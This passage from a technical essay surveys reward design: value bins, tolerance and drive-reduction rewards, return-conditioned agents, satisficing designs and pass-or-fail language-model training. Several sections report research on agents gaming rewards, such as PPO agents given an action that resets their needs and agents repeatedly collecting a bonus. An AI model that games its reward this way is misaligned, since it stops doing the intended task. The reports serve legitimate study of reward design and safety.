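| 1,000,000 | 1 | 10,999 | 13.82 |

Only clipping makes all these numbers equal. The logarithm compresses large numbers far more than h does, but keeps them in order.

Dann and Thangarajah note that the earlier method's proof of convergence wouldn't apply if a logarithm replaced h, because the inverse of a logarithm rises too steeply. DreamerV3 avoids this problem by averaging the bins on the original scale. If a target lies between two bins, it divides the probability between them so that their average equals the target. With bins at 0, 10, 100 and 1,000, for example, a target of 55 would give half the probability to 10 and half to 100. An even gamble between 110 points and nothing would eventually have an estimated value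 of 55, its true average, so this method doesn't introduce the risk aversion that h does.

Disco103 has 601 bins between −300 and 300, and it passes its values through h with a parameter of 0.001 instead of 0.01. As Luo describes it, the rule averages the bins first and reverses the compression afterward. Under that formula, this order would lead an accurate network to value the same gamble at about 33 points instead of 55.

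DreamerV3 also divides large returns by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles when it updates its policy. Without this scaling, the size of the rewards would determine how much weight the policy gave to a small bonus for acting unpredictably, which helps it explore.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, keeps the same kind of bins but uses only the sign of each advantage when it adjusts its policy (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). This weights tasks with small and large returns equally. Like clipping, it discards information about size, but only after comparing the result with the agent's forecast. In the bowling game, if the agent expected five pins, a strike would have a positive advantage and a single pin a negative one, so the agent could still learn to prefer strikes.

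SimbaV2, a network design for simulated robots, scales rewards to fit its bins. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) chose not to shift the rewards, because that could change the best policy in tasks that end. Their algorithm tracks the largest return so far and divides rewards by enough to keep that return within the bins' range. If the top bin were 10 and the largest return so far were 1,000, it would divide by at least 100. If the agent later achieved 2,000, it would divide by at least 200. The old record would then count as at most 5 and the new one as at most 10, so the agent would still have a reason to beat the old record.

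### When the top of the range matters

A network with bins cannot output a value outside their range. In DQN experiments with clipped rewards, some estimates exceeded a million, which would be impossible with bins between −100 and 100. If the range covers all the true values, this limit doesn't affect how the network ranks actions. With a top bin of 200, it can still rank a plan worth 100 above one worth 60.

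Designers can often calculate a suitable range. For instance, *Start Classifying* (2026) uses bins from −0.1 to 1.1 for language models with rewards of 0 or 1. The exact range may also matter little. Disco103 scored between 0.997 and 1.000 in the catching game, on a scale where 1 is ideal play, whether it used its usual bins, a narrower range or no compression.

A range that is too narrow can make an agent indifferent between larger and smaller rewards. Suppose gamma is 0.99 and the top bin is 50, so the algorithm replaces any target above 50 with 50. A reward of 0.4 per step still has its correct value of 40. But rewards of 0.6 and 1 per step, which should have values of 60 and 100, both have an estimated value of 50. The agent has no reason to prefer one to the other, so small errors in the network will determine which it chooses.

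In this case, the learned values stop rising once reward reaches a certain level, even though the designer's reward has no such limit. This level is a plateau rather than a setpoint, because the agent never has a reason to reduce its reward. The plateau depends on the bins and would disappear if the designer raised the top bin to 100.

In *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Osa and Harada (2026) treat a fixed range of values as a fault to correct. They warn that a narrow range discards information about extreme returns and may lead to a worse policy. A very wide range makes each estimate coarser, because a fixed number of bins must cover more values. They argue that no fixed range suits the whole of training, because an agent's early returns can differ greatly from those it earns once it has learned the task. Their algorithm learns the ends of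 the range during training, widening it when targets fall outside it and otherwise keeping it as narrow as possible. On simulated robotics tasks, it matched a fixed range in most cases and did better in some, most notably with humanoid robots.

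## Rewards that measure distance from a target

Some designers write a setpoint directly into the reward, as in the peak reward for the water tank.

A reward that measures distance from a target usually starts as a cost to minimize. Changing the sign turns any cost into a reward, but *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) points out that a cost that cannot fall below zero suggests a well-defined best outcome, while maximization suggests an open-ended pursuit. It cites Harry Klopf, who argued in 1982 that theories built on minimizing deviations from a desired operating point were too limited to explain intelligence.

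### Quadratic costs

Control engineers often use a squared penalty. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents the classic version, the linear quadratic regulator. In its simplest form, the controller pays a cost at each step:

cost = q × e² + r × u²

Here e is the deviation from the target and u is the size of the corrective action. The designer picks the weights q and r to balance accuracy against effort. If the system responds linearly to the controller's actions, the best policy is a simple rule:

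u = −K × e

K depends on the two weights and on how the system responds. For the water tank, e is x − 60 and u is the amount of water added. With both weights at 1, K is 0.62. If the tank holds 80 liters, the controller releases 12.4 liters, then 4.7 of the remaining 7.6 liters of excess, and so on. Starting at 40 liters, it adds the same amounts, and at 60 it does nothing. Raising r to 100 lowers K to 0.095, so the controller corrects more slowly, but its target is still 60 liters.

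The same method can follow a moving target, such as the planned path of a robot arm. The controller then penalizes deviations from the planned positions and control actions.

### Tolerance rewards

A squared penalty can grow without limit, which makes it awkward for comparing learning algorithms. In *DeepMind Control Suite*, Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) presented a set of simulated physical tasks in which almost every reward lies between 0 and 1. They included a linear quadratic task but left it out of the benchmark because its rewards and actions are unbounded.

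Many of the other rewards use a function called "tolerance". It returns 1 while a quantity is within a chosen range and 0 outside it, unless the designer adds a margin over which the reward falls smoothly. For the water tank, a designer might choose a range of 55 to 65 liters, a margin of 20 liters and a reward of 0.1 at the end of the margin. The agent would then earn 1 anywhere in that range, and 0.1 at 35 or 85 liters.

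If the designer changed only the upper limit, from 65 to infinity, the reward would become a plateau. The agent would still lose reward for too low a value, but no longer for one above 65.

The suite contains both kinds of reward. In one task, a pendulum earns 1 while it is within 30 degrees of vertical, so tilting too far either way is a failure. The cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, earns its speed divided by 10, up to a maximum of 1 at 10 meters per second. *Task Aware Dreamer for Task Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists several more one-sided rewards from experiments with the suite, such as keeping a walker's height above 1.2. A cheetah that never reached 10 meters per second in training would never reach that maximum, so its experience would be the same as under a reward that kept rising with speed.

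Tassa and colleagues run episodes of 1,000 steps, so a perfect agent collects a total reward of about 1,000. The target does not apply to that total or to the peak reward.

Recent applications use similar bounded rewards. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a controller for a fusion experiment that must hold hot plasma in a chosen shape. The reward for each part of the shape is

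reward = 2/(1 + 19^(d/8))

where d is the distance from the target in centimeters. The reward is 1 on target, 0.37 at 4 centimeters and 0.1 at 8. The controller's overall reward depends mostly on the part that is furthest off, so precision elsewhere cannot make up for one bad error. Training episodes end if the distance exceeds 16 centimeters, which costs the agent its remaining reward.

*Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) uses language models to estimate how long a disruption will last. According to the paper, using the raw error as a penalty can make training collapse because durations vary so widely. One of its alternatives is a reward that falls from 1 for a perfect estimate to 0 when the error reaches a chosen tolerance. If the reward falls linearly and the tolerance is 30 minutes, an estimate that is 15 minutes too long or too short earns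 0.5. But errors of 40 and 400 minutes both earn 0, so a model isn't rewarded for improving until its error is under 30 minutes.

### Rewarding progress toward the setpoint

These rewards depend on where the agent is. A drive-reduction reward depends on how much closer the agent has come to its setpoint. In 2011, Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, proposed it as a model of animal motivation, building on the psychologist Clark Hull's theory that animals act to reduce needs such as hunger. They define the drive, D, as the distance between the animal's internal state and its setpoint, and the reward as

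reward = D(now) − D(next)

Suppose the tank's drive is its distance from 60 liters. At 30 liters, adding 20 liters earns a reward of 20, and adding 30 earns 30. Adding 50 earns only 10, because the level overshoots to 80. At the setpoint, adding 10 liters earns −10.

Keramati and Gutkin combine an animal's needs into one drive by raising each need's deviation from its target to a power, adding the results and taking a root. For example, with hunger a and thirst b, the drive might be √(a⁴ + b⁴). If the animal is not thirsty, a meal that lowers hunger from 3 to 2 gives a reward of 5, and one that lowers it from 2 to 1 gives a reward of 3. If thirst is 3, the second meal gives a reward of only 0.8. This matches experiments in which hungry rats worked harder for food and thirst weakened animals' responses to it.

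An agent with this reward must observe its own needs, because the same meal earns a positive reward when the agent is hungry and a negative one when it is full. Animals can adapt even to a need they have never had before. The essay *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* describes an experiment in which animals that disliked salt water sought it out the first time they were short of salt. Standard algorithms that learn only from past rewards would typically need new experience to make that change.

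### Why the return cannot exceed the starting drive

Over three steps, the discounted return from drive reduction is

(D0 − D1) + gamma × (D1 − D2) + gamma² × (D2 − D3)

where D0 is the drive at the start and D1 the drive after the first step. D1 appears twice, once with a weight of −1 and once with a weight of gamma, so its total weight is −(1 − gamma). D2 has a total weight of −gamma × (1 − gamma). D3 appears only once. Grouping the terms in the same way for an episode of T steps gives

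return = D0 − (1 − gamma) × sum of gamma^(t − 1) × D_t − gamma^(T − 1) × D_T

where the sum runs from t = 1 to t = T − 1. A drive is a distance, so it cannot be negative, and the formula only ever subtracts from D0. No policy can earn more than D0, however long the episode lasts.

If gamma is 1, the middle term disappears and the return is D0 − D_T, which depends only on the first and last drives. The table gives examples for a tank that starts at 80 liters and runs for 100 steps. The last column uses a different reward, −D at every step.

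| What the agent does | Drive reduction, gamma = 1 | Drive reduction, gamma = 0.99 | −D at every step, gamma = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drains to 60 at once and stays there | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Stays at 80, drains to 60 on the last step | 20 | 7.4 | −1,980 |
| Fills to 100, drains to 60 on the last step | 20 | −5.2 | −3,960 |

Without discounting, the drive-reduction agent has no reason to correct the level before the last step. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, compare this to a one-hour hill walk between two fixed points, with a reward for every step down and a penalty for every step up. If all steps count equally, every route earns the same total reward. With discounting, earlier steps count more, so the best route goes straight down, stays at the bottom as long as possible and climbs only at the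 end.

They conclude that animals must discount future rewards to stay healthy, but this follows from rewarding changes in the drive. An agent whose reward is −D at every step has a reason to correct deviations early even without discounting.

In an endless task with gamma below 1, a reward for drive reduction and a reward of −D at every step rank policies in the same order, because the drive-reduction return equals D0 plus (1 − gamma) times the −D return. Keramati and Gutkin prove the equivalence for paths that end at the setpoint, and *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) derives a similar result for continuous time.

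The factor 1 − gamma matters once the agent has another source of reward. With gamma at 0.99, a drive of 20 reduces a drive-reduction agent's return by the equivalent of only 0.2 per step. If the agent also received a reward of 1 per step for keeping the tank at 80 liters, it would keep the tank there. An agent whose reward was −D would lose 20 per step, so it would drain the tank.

The two rewards also lead to different behavior if the agent can end the run. Suppose it can release only 1 liter per step, so getting from 80 to 60 liters takes 20 steps. Without discounting, an agent whose reward is −D at each step gets −190 if it makes the correction and −20 if it ends the run immediately, so it quits. The drive-reduction agent gets 20 for the correction and nothing for quitting, so it continues. But once it reaches the setpoint it can't gain any more, and if the tank is about to leak it would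 do better to end the run there.

### What homeostatic agents learn to do

A fixed setpoint can produce behavior more complex than correcting each deviation as it occurs. Keramati and Gutkin describe animals that received alcohol after a warning cue. The alcohol lowered their body temperature at first, but the drop faded over eight days. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent learned the same early response because responding early reduced the total deviation. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) adds that such an agent may let one deviation grow in order to reduce another, as when a fever helps the body fight an infection.

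Extra rewards can move the setpoint or override it. Keramati and Gutkin model tempting food by adding a bonus for each portion, regardless of hunger. Suppose the drive is (x − 60)² and each portion raises x by 10. A bonus of 40 then moves the effective setpoint from 60 to 62, so the agent overeats slightly but still stops. If the drive were the plain distance from 60, each portion beyond the setpoint would increase the drive by only 10, so a bonus above 10 would keep the agent eating forever. The bonus also removes the cap on the return, because the agent can eat again as its body uses up energy, and nothing later cancels the bonuses it collects.

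Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained PPO agents that controlled a food supply shared with a partner who could not reach it. At each step the agent could eat or pass food to the partner, and the episode ended if either went without energy for ten steps in a row. Agents rewarded for reducing only their own drive rarely passed food, even when they could see that the partner needed it, but agents shared reliably when half of the partner's drive counted toward their own.

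The selfish agent let the partner starve even though this ended the episode. Under the drive-reduction formula, an agent at its setpoint can earn almost no further reward, which may be why ending the episode didn't deter it.

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI safety and design. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, proposes small simulated worlds for testing agents with several bounded objectives. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) suggests basing an AI's rewards on its internal states, but presents biological regulation as conceptual motivation rather than a design to copy.

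### An easy way to feel satisfied

Metoyer tested whether a cap on the return keeps an agent from gaming a drive-reduction reward. PPO agents learned two tasks in small grid worlds. In DoorKey, they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, they had to use a key to open a locked door and then pick up a ball within 270 steps. Agents that succeeded earned a reward between 0.1 and 1, depending on how quickly they finished.

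Each agent also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Every need started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and grew slightly at each step. A new view lowered the first need by 0.1, while picking up the key or opening the door reduced the corresponding need to zero. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so its starting value, D0, was 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The agent's total reward was the task reward plus any fall in drive or minus any rise.

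The setpoint for each need was zero, the bottom of the scale, so the agents could not overshoot it. The experiments therefore test a capped reward for satisfaction, with no penalty for excess.

In some runs, Metoyer gave the agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. Using it on the first step earned the whole 0.75. Later resets earned back only what the agent had lost while its needs grew. The table shows how many runs ended with the agent succeeding at least 90% of the time. Normalization, a common step in PPO, rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size.

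| Task and growth of needs per step | Normalization | Solved with reset action | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In total, the agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and 71 of 80 without it.

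The agents could have earned more by finishing the task. An agent that never finishes can earn at most 0.75. Metoyer later calculated the returns of successful routes on 200 layouts of each task. With the reset action available, the best routes examined used it once or twice before completing the task, and earned at least 1.46 on every layout. The trained DoorKey agents earned about 0.7.

The agents pressed the reset on only 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the setting, compared with the 14% expected from choosing among the seven actions at random. Their overall behavior remained close to random. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14% to 17% of episodes. Metoyer therefore describes the result as a failure to learn the task, which is more accurate than saying that PPO learned to tamper.

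Metoyer's explanation, which the experiments did not test, is that an agent acting almost at random resets its needs often enough to collect nearly all of the 0.75. The frequent small rewards for relief may then obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. In 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs, the agent reached the goal at least once, typically early in training, but it rarely learned to reach it again.

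The needs helped when the agent could not reset them. With slow growth and normalization on, PPO solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs with the task reward alone, in 20 with the needs added, and in 1 with both the needs and the reset action. A penalty of 0.01 for each reset raised the number of solved runs only to 3, but penalties of 0.1 and 1 each raised it to 20. With the 0.1 penalty, agents in seven runs still used the reset at least once per episode, but this no longer prevented them from learning the task.

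### Repeated rewards and failed predictions

For comparison, Metoyer gave other DoorKey agents a fixed bonus for events such as picking up the key, with no limit on repeats and with normalization off. In all 20 runs, the agents picked up the key repeatedly, about 297 times per episode, for a total bonus of about 77. Finishing the task could earn at most 1, so this reward favored repetition. With the capped reward, normalization off and no reset action, none of the DoorKey agents fell into such a cycle.

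With normalization on, the number of agents that kept picking up the key rose from 0 of 20 when needs grew by 1/160 per step to 9 of 20 at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. At a faster rate of 1/20, agents that did this lost more than 1.2 per episode because their needs for new views and open doors went unmet. The cap had removed the incentive to repeat the same action, but agents still sometimes learned to do so.

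Nine of the 23 predictions Metoyer recorded before the main experiments failed. Metoyer wrongly expected agents to keep using the reset when it carried a penalty of 0.1 and to solve only about 3 of 20 runs. Metoyer also expected the cycling to appear in KeyCorridor, in 12 of 20 runs at the fastest growth rate, but none of those agents was still cycling at the end of training. Under a formula Metoyer had devised, lowering gamma from 0.99 to 0.95 should have nearly eliminated the cycling in DoorKey, but the rate stayed at 7 of 10. Letting agents start near the goal early in training did not help either.

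The reset action made a large difference in both tasks, but the failed predictions show that the reasons for it remain unclear. The experiments also used only one learning algorithm, PPO, with nearly the same settings throughout. Metoyer did not vary the strength of PPO's incentive to act unpredictably, which could matter a lot because the failing agents behave almost at random.

The capped reward removed the gain from endless accumulation, but the agents could still take a shortcut by resetting their needs. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* suggests that many people would probably do something similar if they could, disabling their own homeostatic controls to enjoy pleasure without building up a tolerance to it. Metoyer's agents had a reason to finish the task only because it earned a separate reward. If their needs had been the only source of reward, resetting them at every step would have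 earned the maximum of 0.75.

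## Aiming for a specified total return

An agent aiming for a specified total reward can't tell how far it is from the target unless it knows how much reward it has already collected, whereas an agent aiming for a specified water level can read the current level off a gauge at any moment.

### Nine points or ten

Suppose a designer wants an agent to finish with exactly 10 points. On the first of two steps, the agent gets either 9 or 10 points, with equal probability. On the second, it is always in the same room, where it can take one more point or leave it. It should take the point if it has 9 and leave it if it has 10. An agent that sees both the room and its score can do this every time, but one that sees only the room will miss the target by half a point on average, whether it always takes the point, never takes it or tosses a coin.

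A cap on the total raises the same problem. If points beyond 10 add no value and collecting each point takes a little effort, the effort is worthwhile at 9 points but not at 10. Clipping each reward to 1 would not create this difference, because the next point would count as 1 at both totals.

The score so far can also determine whether a risk is worth taking. Suppose the agent has one step left and can choose between a guaranteed point and an even chance of 3 points or nothing. An agent that maximizes its expected score always gambles, because the gamble yields 1.5 points on average. An agent that aims for 10 takes the guaranteed point if it has 9. If it has 7, it gambles, because the gamble leaves it 1.5 points short on average and the guaranteed point leaves it 2 short. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes a similar pattern in foraging animals, which tend to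 prefer variable food sources when they expect to get less than they need and reliable ones when they expect to get enough.

### Adding a running total to the state

The obvious remedy is to show the agent its score. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, develop this idea under the name stock augmentation. The agent observes the usual state and a number c, called the stock, which starts at minus the requested return. After each reward r, the program updates it:

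new c = (c + r)/gamma

Without discounting, c is the score so far minus the requested total. An agent that should collect three apples starts at −3, moves to −2 after the first apple and reaches 0 after the third. If the same agent starts at −2, it collects two apples.

With discounting, the division by gamma accounts for the lower weight of later rewards. If G is the return from the next step on, the return from the start is r + gamma × G, so

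c + r + gamma × G = gamma × (new c + G)

The left side is the amount by which the whole return will miss the request. It is zero exactly when new c + G is zero, so the agent can use the new c and aim for a return of −c from its current position. For example, suppose gamma is 0.9 and the request is 10. If the agent earns 1 on the first step, c becomes (−10 + 1)/0.9 = −10, so it still needs a return of 10. If it earns nothing, c becomes −11.1, so it needs a return of 11.1, because discounting reduces how much later rewards add to the original return.

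The agent tries to minimize the average of abs(c + return). Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that for objectives like this one, an agent that knows the current state and c gains nothing by also remembering the whole history. The proof requires that multiplying all outcomes by gamma leave their ranking unchanged. Distance from zero meets this condition because multiplying by gamma shrinks every distance by the same factor.

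They also show how to turn such an objective back into an ordinary reward. For the distance from a requested return, the new reward is

abs(c) − abs(c + r)

This is Keramati and Gutkin's drive-reduction reward, with the gap to the requested return as the drive. An apple earns 1 at c = −1 and −1 at c = 0. An algorithm that maximizes reward can therefore learn to stop at a requested total if it can observe c.

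The target applies only to the final total. Without discounting, an agent asked for three apples could collect five and give two back. Similarly, the undiscounted drive-reduction agent had no reason to correct the water level before the last step.

### A sated agent need not make itself hungry

Ávila Pires and colleagues describe two versions of homeostasis. One minimizes the size of c, so it penalizes an excess as much as a shortage. When the agent has several needs, c is a list of numbers, and the objective minimizes their combined distance from zero. The other version penalizes only shortages, on the grounds that an agent that has eaten enough has no reason to make itself hungry again.

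| Final c | Two-sided objective, −abs(c) | One-sided objective, min(c, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 |

An agent with two apples too many would give them back under the two-sided objective, which has a setpoint. It would be indifferent between keeping and returning them under the one-sided objective, which has a plateau.

One of their experiments suggests that a plateau can lead to hoarding even when collecting extra reward takes more time. In a small grid world, an agent had to finish as quickly as possible with at least a requested return. Each missing point counted 50 times as much as an extra step. Trained agents asked for at least 1, 2 and 3 points collected 1.41, 2.47 and 3.62 on average. When the weight on missing points rose from 50 to 500, they collected 3.38, 4.75 and 5.83, although the change should have made little difference to an ideal agent.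 Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that errors in the agents' forecasts caused this, because a heavy penalty magnifies even a small predicted chance of falling short. The plateau agent with a noisy gauge overfilled its tank for a similar reason.

### Requesting a score in Pong

To test the two-sided objective, Ávila Pires and colleagues built DηN, a version of DQN that receives c as an extra input. For each action, it predicts the probabilities of different returns instead of a single average, because two actions with the same average can differ in how often they hit the target. If the agent needs one more point, a guaranteed point is better than an even chance of 0 or 2.

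In a grid where one cell gave a reward of 2 and another gave −1, a single trained agent was asked for total returns from −8 to 7 and achieved them with average errors of at most 0.15. In another grid, the only reward was 2 and gamma was 0.5, so the reward counted for 1 on the second step, 0.5 on the third and 0.25 on the fourth. Discounting normally encourages an agent to collect a reward early, but when this agent was asked for a return of 0.25, it waited until the fourth step, when the discounted reward matched the request.

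The harder test was Pong, in which each player gains a point by getting the ball past the other's paddle. The reward was 1 for each point the agent scored and −1 for each point it conceded, so to meet a negative request it had to let its opponent win points. At the start of each training game, the program drew a random request between −9 and 9. The experimenters cut games from 30 minutes to 25 seconds. With gamma at 0.997 and 15 decisions per second, a point counts for 0.32 after 25 seconds and 0.07 after a minute, so play late in a 30-minute game could hardly have changed the return.

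The table shows averages over 12 training runs.

| Requested return | Return obtained | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

The same network came close to six of these seven requested returns. Even when the requested return is 0, the agent has to keep defending, because otherwise the opponent scores.

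Ávila Pires and colleagues think the request for 4 failed because the training data contained too few games with such a high return. They could not reproduce the other results without a technique they call stock editing. The ball moves in the same way whatever the request, so the program can replay a recorded rally with a different value of c to train the network for another target. They also turned off the random repetition of actions that researchers often add to Atari games, so the experiment doesn't show how well the agent would hit its targets with it on.

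### Networks that imitate a requested return

Researchers had already tried giving a network a desired return as an input. *Decision Transformer* (2021) describes a system that trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on recorded runs. During training, the network receives the recent states and actions, along with the reward still to come in the recording, and learns to predict the next action. A user then enters a desired return, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the reward arrives. If the user requests 10 points and the system has earned 9, the input is 1. Without discounting, this input is the stock with its sign reversed.

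In the original experiments, requested and obtained returns were highly correlated on every task and matched almost perfectly on some, including Pong and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

Control was much weaker in later experiments. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) trained the system on recordings of a simulated four-legged robot and tracked the remaining request during each run. The remaining request should have ended near zero, but it fell steadily to far below zero for every request because the robot kept collecting reward after reaching the requested amount. The network gave most of its attention to the states and little to the request.

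Tanaka and colleagues changed the network so it had to process the request separately. The table shows average errors on a scale where the smallest request is 0 and the largest is 100. For the robots, it also gives the type of recording.

| Task | Original system | Modified system |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, mixed-skill recordings | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| Pong | 20.4 | 10.4 |
| Q*bert | 184.1 | 40.7 |
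| HalfCheetah, medium-skill recordings | 36.9 | 36.3 |

The modification helped a lot on some tasks but hardly at all on HalfCheetah with medium-skill recordings. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, also found large gaps between requested and obtained returns in several versions of the system, and that changing the request on HalfCheetah made almost no difference. The method therefore does not reliably produce the near-perfect match reported in 2021.

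Their remedy penalizes the network when requesting a higher return leads to an action with a lower estimated value. They prove that, under idealized conditions, a network trained this way approaches pure maximization as the requested return grows without limit. Researchers commonly evaluate such systems by entering very large requests, so a system with an input for a target can serve as an ordinary maximizer. Bista warns that too high a request may also take the network outside the range of its training data.

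Chance causes a further problem, which *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) illustrates with a gambling game. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 10 or -10 with equal probability. A network given a target of 10 will gamble, because every recording with that return contains a winning gamble, but its average return will be 0. More data would not help, because every recording with a return of 10 would still be a win. The paper shows that this kind of training can reliably achieve only goals that do not depend on luck, and proposes using an expected return as the target instead.

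### On target only on average

SatisfIA, a volunteer research project on AI safety, designs agents that aim for a given expected total. It calls the requested value an aspiration. Its agents don't merely try to get at least that much, because an agent with only a lower limit could still maximize. The project's basic algorithm plans with a model of the world instead of learning from reward:

1. For each state and action, it calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that are still possible.
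2. It chooses one action expected to lead to the requested total or less, and another expected to lead to that total or more.
3. It picks between them at random, with probabilities that make the expected total equal the request.
4. It passes an adjusted request on to the next state and repeats the process.

If the model is correct and the request lies between the lowest and highest possible expected totals, the algorithm provably meets it on average, though a single run can miss. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent that can buy one apple or none on each of two days and wants one apple on average. On the first day it tosses a coin to decide whether to buy. Whatever the result, it begins the second day with a request for half an apple, so it tosses again. It gets no apples a quarter of the time, one apple half the time and two apples a quarter of the time. The DηN objective would instead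 have the agent buy an apple on one day and none on the other.

The result depends on whether we average the outcomes before or after measuring their distance from the target. Suppose an agent with a target of 60 liters fills a 100-liter tank with probability 0.6 and empties it with probability 0.4. The average level is 60 liters, so the distance between the average and the target is zero. But the tank is 40 liters over the target 60% of the time and 60 liters under it 40% of the time, so the average distance from the target is 48 liters.

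The same arithmetic could be disastrous when the stakes are higher. SatisfIA gives the example of asking an agent to return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. The agent could meet this request on average by choosing at random between maximizing and minimizing the temperature, which would cause either a runaway greenhouse effect or an ice age.

The basic algorithm can avoid this by choosing moderate actions, but moderation is hard to define one step at a time. In another example, an agent wants 14 apples within a week and can harvest or eat up to six a day. A rule that kept the total it still needed away from the lowest and highest totals it could still reach made it harvest the maximum on the first two days. A rule against extreme daily harvests made it do nothing for four days and then harvest heavily at the end.

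Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend the method to several quantities and to ranges of acceptable values, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. Their guarantee also covers only expected totals. They suggest favoring actions that reduce the spread of outcomes, as one consideration among several. They also consider some randomness among adequate actions a safety measure, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

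### Who holds the target?

In all these designs, someone outside the agent can change the target. With a request of 2, the Pong agent tries to outscore its opponent, and with a request of −2, the same network lets the opponent get ahead. Training taught the network to match whatever request it received, without favoring either result. A language model can similarly learn to write answers of a requested length.

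During a game, the Pong agent behaves as if it had an internal target, since it corrects its score in both directions. But the surrounding program stores the running total and does the subtraction, and the network receives only the difference. If the program reset c to −2 after every point, the network would probably keep choosing actions that score points, however far ahead the agent was.

SatisfIA aims for this separation by treating the goal as an input and proposing that people write the decision algorithm themselves, rather than letting it emerge from training. The Pong network had to learn how to use the requested return, which may be why it failed when the request was 4.

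Ávila Pires and colleagues also mention training a separate agent for each number of apples, with a reward that arrives only when the agent collects the last apple it needs. They consider this wasteful because every new number might require another agent. Such an agent would not be told how many apples to collect, so if it learned to count to three, it would have learned that number in training. But unless there were a penalty for collecting more apples, its reward would give it no reason to stop at three.

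## Pass-or-fail rewards and length limits in language-model training

Many language models learn from a reward much like the one for collecting the last apple. The model writes a whole answer, then a program checks it and gives it a single score.

### One score per answer

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes a complete training system that others can copy. The system trained a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, on about 17,000 math problems with whole-number answers. A correct answer earned 1 and any other answer earned −1. Each action was the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word), and an answer could be up to 20,480 tokens long. Training raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult math competition, from near 0% to 50%.

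Every token in an answer received the same credit or blame, so this system had no discounting.

Recent research uses similar methods. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) trains two smaller models on the same problems, with 16 answers per problem, each limited to about 4,000 tokens. For agents that act over many turns, *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) defines the objective as maximizing total reward while finishing the task within a fixed number of steps. These are academic experiments, and companies may train their largest models differently.

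If a model's chance of passing is p, its expected reward under DAPO's scoring is 2p − 1, which cannot exceed 1. The reward has a plateau because an answer cannot be more than correct. But raising the chance of passing from 98% to 99% adds 0.02, as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. The model therefore has the same reason as the plateau agent with the leaky tank to keep reducing its risk of failure, which it can do by checking its work once more.

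### When every attempt passes

DAPO builds on an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which does without a value function. The model answers the same problem several times, and the algorithm compares each score with the others:

advantage = (score − group mean)/group standard deviation

The group mean is a moving baseline, like the running average in reward centering. The table shows the advantages for a group of eight attempts.

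| Attempts that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None to score | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | None to score |

Giving failures a score of 0 instead of −1 would leave these numbers unchanged, because the formula cancels any shift or change of scale.

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, their scores are equal, so the algorithm has no better attempt to reinforce. Every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Since this also happens when every attempt fails, a zero advantage doesn't mean the model is satisfied. After eight passes, the model keeps the habits that produced the correct answers and will use them on the next problem.

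If the designer then gives a reward of 2 for an unusually elegant solution, and one attempt in eight earns it, that attempt has an advantage of 2.65. The seven ordinary correct answers fall from an advantage of zero to −0.38. Training pushes the model toward the higher score, as it does with reward centering.

DAPO treats the pause in learning as wasted computing time. As training went on, the number of problems that the model solved on every attempt grew, which left fewer to learn from. DAPO therefore discards problems that the model always solves or always fails, and draws new ones until the batch is full of problems that it solves only some of the time. Adding this step raised the AIME score from 42% to 50%. *Learning from Hard Prompts* goes further by increasing the advantage of rare correct answers to hard problems.

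### Answers that run too long

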